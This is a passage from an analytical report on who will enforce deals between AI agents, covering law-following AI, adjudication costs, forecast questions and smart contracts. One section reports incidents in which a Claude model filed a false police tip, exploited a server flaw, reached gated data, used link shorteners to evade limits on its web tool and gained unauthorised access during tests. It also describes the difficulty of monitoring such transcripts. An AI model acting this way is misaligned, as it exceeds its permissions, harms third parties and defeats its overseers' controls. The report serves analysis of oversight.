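Sellers could try to avoid these rules by moving to a lenient country, as Chaffer and colleagues warn. Shipping again suggests a partial answer, since ports inspect foreign ships whatever their flag. A country could likewise require any agent that sells to its residents to register, wherever the agent's owner is. It could enforce this through the payment companies and marketplaces within its reach, but a direct x402 sale between two wallets might escape the rule.

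### Eighty-one days to report a false tip

Knowing who owns an agent doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice what it did. On 18 July 2026 Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model said in a form on a Philadelphia police website that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police found out on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. The tip had been marked as spam in the website's records and had never reached an investigator. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for the delay.

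Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published a wider report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the real-world impact minimal. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. If the owner had been less willing, an authority would have needed a legal order to get the records or to have web access cut off.

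Earlier incidents show that even the company that holds the records can find them hard to search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. Staff discovered those in August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident from January.

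The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found no further incident as serious as the four already known. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 working years. Any authority inspecting agents' records at this scale will therefore need AI to do most of the reading, and will have to trust that AI. The missed incident also suggests that outside scrutiny helps, since preparing records for someone else exposed a gap in the company's own search.

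These cases were tests and internal uses, not trades. Some frauds in trade would surface sooner, because a cheated buyer has more reason to complain than a police department has to reread its spam. But a dishonest seller would hide its records rather than search them for fraud. A seller that made one fraudulent 26-cent sale every second would take in about $1.8 million in 81 days.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

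If detection is this slow, it would be better to have agents that don't cheat in the first place. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that agents should be loyal to their principals only within the law and should refuse illegal orders. It calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". Older proposals of this kind required programmers to translate each law into code, but current models can read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language.

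O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to limit agents by law rather than by a developer's own values. Elected legislatures make laws, the sources of law are widely agreed, and courts can settle what an unclear law means, while ethics has no such procedure. Their proposal would place legal duties directly on agents without giving them the full rights of legal persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) compares this arrangement with existing legal forms. The details are far from settled. More than forty scholars discussed them at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise the ideas without claiming a consensus.

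A law-following seller would not pass off last month's hotel prices as tonight's, because that is fraud. If most agents followed the law, the state could spend less on policing and would have less reason to search people's records. But the proposal concentrates on serious matters such as criminal and constitutional law. Two honest agents can still disagree about whether yesterday's prices count as "recent", and sending too many requests to a booking site may not break any law.

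Someone also has to make sure that agents follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents won't do so by default, because current training methods don't guarantee it and some principals will want agents that will break the law for them. Competition may favour such agents, since agents in the simulated second-hand markets described earlier earned more when told to exploit other traders.

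Penalties after the event are one remedy. A law could make developers, deployers or users liable for an agent that isn't law-following, or let people cancel contracts that such an agent tricked them into. O'Keefe and colleagues don't think this is enough where the stakes are high, because lawbreaking by a capable agent may be hard to detect, causation may be hard to prove, and the company responsible may have too little money to pay.

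They would therefore test agents before deployment in sensitive government jobs. They are less sure about private agents, because requiring official approval could hold back innovation and restrict personal liberty. A lighter rule would make developers disclose which laws they tell their agents to follow and how reliably the agents follow them.

Agents could help enforce the rules by refusing to deal with any agent that lacks a certificate showing it passed such tests. More drastically, chip makers could build hardware that runs only certified agents.

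Testing agents has a big advantage over policing trades because there are far fewer models than transactions. But a test only covers a model with the instructions and tools it had at the time, and its principal can change those afterwards. Testing could reduce the number of frauds, but someone would still need to detect and punish the rest.

### How many people would it take?

The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose agents make a billion trades a year and 0.1% of them lead to a dispute. That gives a million cases. If an adjudicator can decide 2,000 cases a year, or about one an hour, the authority needs 500 adjudicators. If software settles 95% of the cases, 50,000 are left and 25 adjudicators are enough. In general, with *N* trades, a dispute rate *d*, a share *s* settled by software and *K* cases per adjudicator, the number needed is

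*Nd*(1 − *s*)/*K*.

| Dispute rate | Cases a year | Adjudicators without software | Adjudicators if software settles 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 50 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 500 | 25 |
| 1% | 10 million | 5,000 | 250 |
| 15% | 150 million | 75,000 | 3,750 |

The last row is close to the share of deals that went bad in those second-hand markets under ordinary instructions. Real buyers wouldn't complain about all of these. But a buyer's agent can file a complaint with almost no effort, so disputes could also be more common than they are among people.

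Settling 95% of cases by software is optimistic but not absurd, since eBay's software resolved about 90% of disputes on the site. The assumption of an hour per case is more doubtful. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which rules on complaints against banks and insurers, received about 306,000 complaints in the year to March 2025 and charged firms £650 for a typical case. At that price, a million cases would cost £650 million.

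Public adjudication is affordable for small purchases only if software handles nearly all of it. If an adjudicator costs $150,000 a year including overheads, 500 of them add 7.5 cents to every trade. That is negligible on a $500 dataset, but it is 29% of the 26-cent average that Hodge found on x402. With 25 adjudicators, the cost falls below 0.4 cents a trade, not counting the software.

Software also makes mistakes. If it decides 950,000 cases and gets 2% wrong, it makes 19,000 wrong rulings a year. Some losers will appeal, including many who deserved to lose. If a share *a* of the software's rulings goes to a human on appeal, the number of adjudicators becomes

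*Nd*(1 − *s* + *sa*)/*K*.

An appeal rate of 5% nearly doubles the staff, from 25 to 49, and a rate of 20% raises it to 120. If losing agents always appeal because appeals are free, the authority needs 500 adjudicators, as many as it would without the software. A fee would discourage pointless appeals, but even a one-dollar fee would also stop agents from appealing wrong rulings over 26 cents.

The software's errors would also tend to repeat. A human adjudicator who misreads a file gets one case wrong, whereas a flaw in the software could cause the same error in thousands of cases, and a seller that discovered the flaw could exploit it every time. But staff who find a flaw can correct it and decide all the affected cases again, which no human court could do. Looking for flaws would also take few staff. One adjudicator who spent a year re-deciding 2,000 random cases could measure an error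 rate of 2% to within about 0.6 percentage points, assuming that the adjudicator's own decisions were right.

The authority might not need to rule on every case. It could handle a million complaints about one seller in a single investigation, in which staff check a sample of files, estimate the total loss and order the seller to repay it. The FTC already uses complaints in roughly this way. Grouping cases works well when a seller cheats everyone in the same way, but it helps little with a million unrelated disputes.

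### When the enforcer is the danger

A public body with the power to trace, judge and stop agents could do a lot of harm. Large companies may capture it, because they supply much of its expertise and can afford to lobby. They can also afford registration and testing more easily than small rivals. Chaffer and colleagues cite research suggesting that even uncertainty about liability tends to favour companies big enough to manage it. In Ogilvie's account, Champagne's fairs declined when their rulers began to favour privileged groups.

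Private enforcers are also vulnerable to capture, as Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows. The risk of capture is therefore a poor reason to prefer them in every case, and a better reason to have more than one enforcer. Merchants at the Champagne fairs could choose among several courts, and a trader who can appeal a regulator's decision to an independent court has some of the same protection.

Officials could also use a register of agents for surveillance. Combined with payment records, it would let them see what everyone's agent had bought, read or asked for. Blycha and colleagues try to avoid this with a register that confirms that an identified person is behind an agent without disclosing who it is. Each entry could be linked to a national digital identity. But for the register to help a cheated buyer, someone must be able to reveal the name in a dispute. Privacy then depends on who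 can reveal it and whether they need a court's permission. A pattern of purchases may also identify a person even if the name is never revealed.

The power to stop an agent may be even more dangerous. If most trade passes through agents, a government could shut a firm out of the economy by cancelling its registration. Automation makes this worse because officials can check a government by refusing unlawful orders, and an office of 25 has fewer people who might refuse than an office of 500.

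In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a human prison warden in the United States who fabricates a doctor's note to deny a prisoner essential medicine can be sued. If an AI system running the prison did the same, the prisoner might have no one to sue, because the system isn't a "person" under the relevant statute, the medical staff were deceived, and the state may be immune. A firm could face a similar problem if an automated regulator wrongly froze its payments. O'Keefe and colleagues propose allowing only demonstrably law-following AI in such roles and creating a new right to sue the government for what its AI agents do.

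Rules made too early could also lock in the wrong requirements. A law that prescribed today's identifiers or tests might be useless for next year's models and hard to repeal. O'Keefe and colleagues respond to this risk with a "minimally viable" policy that aims to prevent some of the worst outcomes and leaves the rest for later correction. Duties that don't depend on the technology, such as keeping records and naming a responsible party, should stay useful longer than technical standards. An agency can revise those standards more often than a legislature can.

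The simplest reply to all these objections is to use the state only as a backup. Card networks, marketplaces and arbitrators would handle ordinary disputes, and courts would step in when a loser refused to pay or an enforcer abused its power. New York's diamond dealers worked this way, with state courts available to confirm their arbitrators' awards. If private bodies settled 99.9% of a million disputes, only 1,000 would reach a court. The state would need no general record of trades, and different private enforcers could try different rules.

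This works only for people whom a private enforcer protects. It may leave out buyers who paid by irreversible transfer and customers who overpay because sellers' agents colluded. Their cases will rarely reach court unless a public authority or a consumer group has the right to investigate and bring them.

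## How can the evidence be turned into a forecast?

Nobody can score the forecast "agent economies will need standing enforcement institutions", because a need is a claim about what would happen without them, and only one of the two histories ever happens. If marketplaces police agents and trade grows, it might have grown anyway. Trade may also stay small when nobody polices agents, but the cause could be either fraud or lack of interest. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about any powerful new AI system in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, writing that what it will do at scale, among others who adapt to it, is "unobservable by construction".

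A forecaster can ask about observable events. The Manifold question *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* comes from a study to find which questions AI experts considered the best indicators of a larger risk. Forecasters can use the same method to find questions about enforcement.

The forecast needs careful wording. Takshashila Institution's *The Coming Era of Autonomous Economies* (2026) reports more than 165 million x402 payments by April 2026, so a threshold based on the number of payments could be met with almost no real trade. State of AI Report's *Will AI Agents Do Your Shopping?* separates sales that AI influenced, about 20% of online holiday spending in 2025, from the far smaller share that agents completed, a distinction retailers have an incentive to blur.

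### Three questions with observable answers

**Will most open venues add an enforcer?** This question covers the ten largest venues by value, as of 31 December 2026, where agents with different owners trade and only the seller can refund a cheated buyer. A venue can be a marketplace, a directory of services or a payment protocol. The ranking leaves out self-payments and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, as Hodge did for x402. The question is judged on 31 December 2030 and again on 31 December 2035. On each date, the answer is yes if more than half of the surviving venues have a body that accepts complaints from any trader, has no stake in the deal, and has fined, suspended or taken money from at least ten traders in the past year. Software counts if it decides disputed facts, but a program that only releases money on preset conditions does not. A ban on agents does not count either, such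 as the guidelines that eMarketer says stop them from placing orders on Walmart's website. If fewer than five venues survive, the question is void.

Whoever scores this should also record which venues closed because of fraud, since those closures suggest a need in the strong sense. If a venue added an enforcer only because a law required it, that is weak evidence of need.

**Do buyers lose more where nobody polices sellers?** A study counts if researchers with no financial interest make at least 1,000 purchases each in venues with and without an enforcer, matching the kinds of goods and the prices. The loss rate is the share of their spending that goes to goods that never arrive or don't match their description, after subtracting refunds. The question has two deadlines, the end of 2030 and the end of 2035. For each, the answer is yes if the loss rate in the largest such study published by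 then is at least three times as high without an enforcer as with one, and the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. If no such study has been published by a deadline, the question is void for that deadline.

A sample of 2,000 purchases, with 1,000 in each group, would be large enough to detect a difference between failure rates of 3% and 1%. The expected counts would be 30 failures and 10, a gap of about three standard errors. At the x402 average of 26 cents per purchase, the sample would cost $520. But dishonest sellers may prefer venues that don't police them, so a large gap wouldn't prove that enforcement changes anyone's behaviour. A venue could test whether it does by introducing a dispute process for randomly chosen categories of goods first.

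**Will a public body stop an agent from trading?** The answer is yes if, by the end of 2030 or of 2035, a public authority in the EU or a G20 country has used a law that refers to AI agents, or to software that acts for someone, to suspend or cancel a particular agent's registration, credentials or permission to trade. General powers over companies, fraud or AI models don't count, because governments already have those.

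The probabilities here and in the rest of the forecast are the author's judgement.

| Answer is yes | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Most open venues add an enforcer | 40% | 60% |
| Losses are at least three times as high without an enforcer, if a study appears | 70% | 60% |
| A public body has stopped an agent from trading | 20% | 50% |

The figure for losses falls over time because buyers' agents should get better at checking what they buy. The other figures rise because venues and legislatures usually act only after something has gone wrong.

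### Will cheap bargaining shrink the enforcer's job?

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts by private agreement if bargaining cost nothing. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to bring bargaining costs closer to zero. At very little cost, agents could learn prices, write contracts and check that the other side has performed. Cheaper checks would also deter some breaches.

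Prices could also replace some penalties. Shahidi and colleagues point to the internet company Cloudflare, which lets website owners charge agents for each page the agents collect. A hotel-booking site that charged for every request would have less need to punish heavy users, because they would pay for the load they caused.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines a delivery truck's agent paying residents a fee to drive down their street, or taking another route if the fee is too high. In this scheme, escrow, reputation and instant checks would handle most enforcement. The agents of 10,000 residents could also form a bargaining group in a moment, which might make it easier to organise the boycotts that individual buyers tend to leave to others.

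Yet Krier doesn't expect enforcers to disappear. If the delivery company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, a court has to be able to make it pay, and Krier calls this "a non-negotiable role for the state". Shahidi and colleagues also warn that agents make false identities harder to detect, and that someone banned from a platform can open another account. So even the strongest argument for easy bargaining implies that there will be fewer disputes, not that there will be none, and someone will still have to settle those that remain.

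### Can software make breaches impossible?

*The Agent Economy* takes a harder line, arguing that the smart contract has to be "the judge and the executioner" because nobody can shame, imprison or meaningfully fine an agent. This argument is good for agents with no owner, but much weaker for the travel agency's agent, since a cheated seller can sue the agency.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) makes a more convincing proposal. Two parties write their terms in a formal language that a machine can check. The agent then works inside a sealed program, the Airlock, which holds any money or documents and is the agent's only connection to the outside. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action will respect the terms whatever happens next. The Airlock checks the proof, which is easy even if finding it was hard, and blocks the action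 if the proof fails.

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights away and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may book only hotels rated 7 out of 10 or higher, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but cannot prove that the hotel's rating is high enough, so the booking doesn't go through. A fraudulent email asking for the passport fails in the same way. The agency collects its €300 fee only when the agent proves that the bookings and the visa are in place. If that hasn't happened after 30 days, the family gets the money back.

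Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold even if the agent is malicious, provided the Airlock works as designed and the description of the outside services is accurate. But the terms can be wrong, as when a contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require the dates to match. Some terms also need judgement. The hotel ratings come from an AI model that both sides choose in advance, and a hotel could tailor its description to get a higher rating from that model. In the hotel-data sale, a proof might show that the file came from an agreed source, but not that the source was right.

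*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) accepts that smart contracts for complex work will probably need an "AI judge" to decide whether the work meets the terms. If the judge serves many traders, has no stake in their deals and can move their money, it passes all three tests for a standing enforcement institution. The technical approach therefore tends to create a new software enforcer when work is hard to check.

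Public money is going into this approach. The British research agency ARIA has committed nearly £50 million to a programme on secure coordination between agents, according to its *Scaling Trust*. The programme's 2026 thesis proposes that agents make contracts "without intermediaries", partly because an intermediary platform can control identities, rules and fees, and see everything. However, according to the thesis, the most secure cryptographic methods are still impractical for many uses, while secure hardware is practical but gives weaker guarantees. *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes an ARIA project in which agents wrote useful contracts and enforced them as smart contracts.

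### Why might institutions still be necessary?

Trivedi and colleagues call an AI system "solipsistic" if its developers train it as though the rest of the world will not react to it. Such a system learns to exploit patterns in past data, but those patterns break down after its release because people and other systems change their behaviour. In one scenario, rival booking agents make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users, and restaurants respond by overbooking. Every agent does its job well, yet tables stand empty while hundreds of people can't get one. A superintelligent system built this way would excel at fixed tasks, but Trivedi and colleagues argue that it would be unlikely to cooperate, because cooperation depends on how everyone adapts to everyone else.

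The paper also argues that competition can favour cooperation over cheating if partners meet repeatedly and can recognise each other, reputation and punishment work, and bad strategies have time to lose before they do much damage. These conditions can be hard to meet because agents are often anonymous, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind shell companies. The need for repeated meetings fits the *CoopEval* experiments, in which competition between models helped when the same players stayed together.

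This argument is conceptual and doesn't show that the missing institutions must punish anyone. Trivedi and colleagues also count reputation systems and shared classifications of conduct as institutions. *AI Mediators* (2026) argues for mediating how people design their agents, which could prevent some conflicts without penalties.

The case for an institution that can punish is stronger when someone has to identify the culprit. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note that the law must establish which AI caused a harm, and that agents can copy, split and merge. The American Arbitration Association adds that agents can create large numbers of false identities and histories, though it sells dispute resolution and benefits if people believe this. Jurcys and Fenwick, in *Copyright and Agentic Governance*, warn that cheap bargaining between agents can also lead to conflict and collusion. The victims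 of collusion may never have signed a contract that software could enforce. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that protecting outsiders requires further institutions.

Enforcement can combine code and courts. Blycha and colleagues note that the Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, concluded in 2021 that English law can support legally binding smart contracts, though questions about remedies remain open.

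Much of the disagreement is about how much valuable trade has terms a machine can check. If most valuable trade does, Ciliberto and colleagues' approach could replace a lot of enforcement. If agents mainly buy advice, repairs or data about the outside world, someone will still have to judge quality.

### Would more capable agents keep agreements better?

More capable models can help both buyers detect cheating and sellers cheat. In the earlier example of repeated trade, where cheating paid 3 and an honest deal paid 2, a seller whose buyers noticed one breach in four stayed honest only if its discount factor δ was at least 0.8. If better models double the detection rate to one in two, the threshold falls to 0.67. But if the seller's model also finds a fraud worth 5 instead of 3, the threshold rises to 0.86, above the original 0.8.

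Whether stronger models help cheats or buyers more probably depends on the goods. Stronger models can find proofs and test software, and a cheat gains little from persuasive writing when the buyer can run the program. But a buyer of last March's hotel prices has to rely on evidence that a stronger model can forge. Trivedi and colleagues add that more capable systems exploit opportunities faster, which can upset arrangements that worked before. A gap between the buyer's and seller's models would also matter, since a firm with an old model may not notice frauds that a newer one would catch.

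More capable agents seem more likely to help trade without an enforcer than to harm it. Businesses can choose goods and terms that their agents can check, and will probably do so more often as the tools improve.

### A worked forecast for 2035

The forecast is about who will judge and penalise most breaches of deals between agents with different owners, measured by the value of the deals. The four possible outcomes, set out at the start, are no standing enforcer, one run by the agents, a private one or a public one.

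The forecast starts from the seven trading communities. Genoa and the Champagne fairs had public courts, eBay and Silk Road had private enforcers, and the diamond dealers ran their own enforcement. California's prison gangs had a stake in the trade they governed, so they count as having no standing enforcer. The Maghribis count half as having no standing enforcer and half as public, because historians disagree about their use of courts. Because seven cases are very few, the calculation adds half a case to every outcome so that none gets a probability of zero.

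Each adjustment then doubles a weight, halves it or leaves it alone. Anything finer would suggest a precision that the evidence doesn't have.

- **Cheap identities** halve the weights for no enforcer and for an enforcer run by agents, because reputation and voting both suffer when one party can use many names.
- **Partner turnover** halves those weights again. It also halves the weight for public enforcers, since agents can trade across borders and be gone before a court sits, and doubles the weight for private ones, which can follow traders across borders.
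- **Model capability** doubles the weight for no enforcer, because agents will be able to check more deals for themselves.
- **Payment** could go either way. If most money moves through systems that can reverse a payment, the weight for private enforcers doubles. If most of it moves irreversibly, that weight halves and the weight for no enforcer doubles.

| | No standing enforcer | Run by agents | Private | Public |
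|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Cheap identities | × ½ | × ½ | × 1 | × 1 |
| Partner turnover | × ½ | × ½ | × 2 | × ½ |
| Model capability | × 2 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Weight before payment | 1 | 0.375 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Probability if payments are mostly reversible | 8% | 3% | 78% | 12% |
| Probability if payments are mostly irreversible | 31% | 6% | 39% | 24% |
| **Forecast (author's judgement)** | **15%** | **4%** | **66%** | **15%** |

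With reversible payments, for example, the private weight becomes 10 out of 12.875, or 78%. The last row gives reversible payments a 70% chance, so the private figure is 0.7 × 78% + 0.3 × 39%, or 66%. The 70% is also a judgement. The Finanser's *How will Agentic AI change payments and finance?* (2026) points out that merchants already accept cards. Cards suit tiny payments badly, but larger purchases probably make up most of the value.

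Changing one assumption at a time gives these results, with rounding:

| Changed assumption | No standing enforcer | Run by agents | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 4% | 66% | 15% |
| No adjustment for cheap identities | 24% | 6% | 58% | 13% |
| No adjustment for partner turnover | 26% | 7% | 37% | 30% |
| Capability helps cheats more (× ½ instead of × 2) | 5% | 4% | 73% | 18% |
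| Payments are certain to be mostly irreversible | 31% | 6% | 39% | 24% |
| Champagne counts as private enforcement | 13% | 3% | 75% | 9% |

The forecast depends most on partner turnover, followed closely by irreversible payment. If agents settled into long relationships with a few suppliers, private enforcement would lose its large lead. Turnover overlaps with easily changed identities, because a seller that changes its name looks like a new partner. The forecast may therefore count the same problem twice and overestimate how likely private enforcement is.

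The forecast depends even more on the choice of measure than on these assumptions. If deals are counted by number instead of value, most could be purchases worth a few cents that nobody ever judges. On that measure, the author would put the probability of "no standing enforcer" at about 60%.

The 15% for no standing enforcer includes the possibility that agents need one but nobody builds it, so it is also not the probability that agents can do without one.

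### What if one company ran most of the agents?

If one firm owned the agents on both sides of a deal, a breach would only move money between its own accounts. The firm could handle the breach like a dispute between departments, so these deals don't count in the forecast. The firm's customers and rivals would still need protection, probably from a competition authority.

More likely, one company would run agents for millions of different owners. It would know which account stood behind each agent, and it could suspend a cheat's account and share warnings instantly. That would largely stop cheats from returning under new identities, and the author would then raise the probability of private enforcement to about 85%. But the company would be judging its own customers, and perhaps selling to them too. Shahidi and colleagues warn that an agent supplied by a platform may steer people towards what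 suits the platform. Trivedi and colleagues add that a single system is a single point of failure, so one mistaken rule could affect most of the economy at once.

### What others have forecast

Most published forecasts estimate how much people will buy through agents. eMarketer expects AI platforms to account for 1.5% of retail e-commerce in 2026, or $20.9 billion. For 2030, Morgan Stanley's *Here Come the Shopping Bots* estimates $190 billion to $385 billion of US online spending, and Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) estimates $300 billion to $500 billion, or 15% to 25% of the market. Mastercard, which would process many of the payments, expects one in ten online shoppers to buy through agents routinely by 2030, according to The Paypers.

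These forecasts define agent shopping differently, so they can be compared only roughly. Spending would have to grow by about 74% a year from eMarketer's figure to reach the bottom of Morgan Stanley's range, and by about 121% a year to reach the top of Bain's. The forecasts mostly concern agents that buy from ordinary shops, where card networks already handle disputes, so even if they prove right, they will be weak evidence about trade between agents.

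Forecasts about rules are scarcer. The probability stood at 38% in Manifold's thinly traded market *Will the US recognize AI property rights under federal law before 2040?* Federal recognition would make it easier for agents to trade with no owner to sue.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes two forecasts about enforcement. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule that assigns liability for purchases by AI agents. The other is that a US state will require businesses to accept cancellations and claims from consumers' agents. The report, which investors publish, has graded 69 of its past forecasts and counts 33 (48%) as hits. One miss was the forecast that a major retailer would report more than 5% of its online sales from agents' purchases. The liability rule would be early evidence for private enforcement, and the report will grade that forecast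 in 2027.
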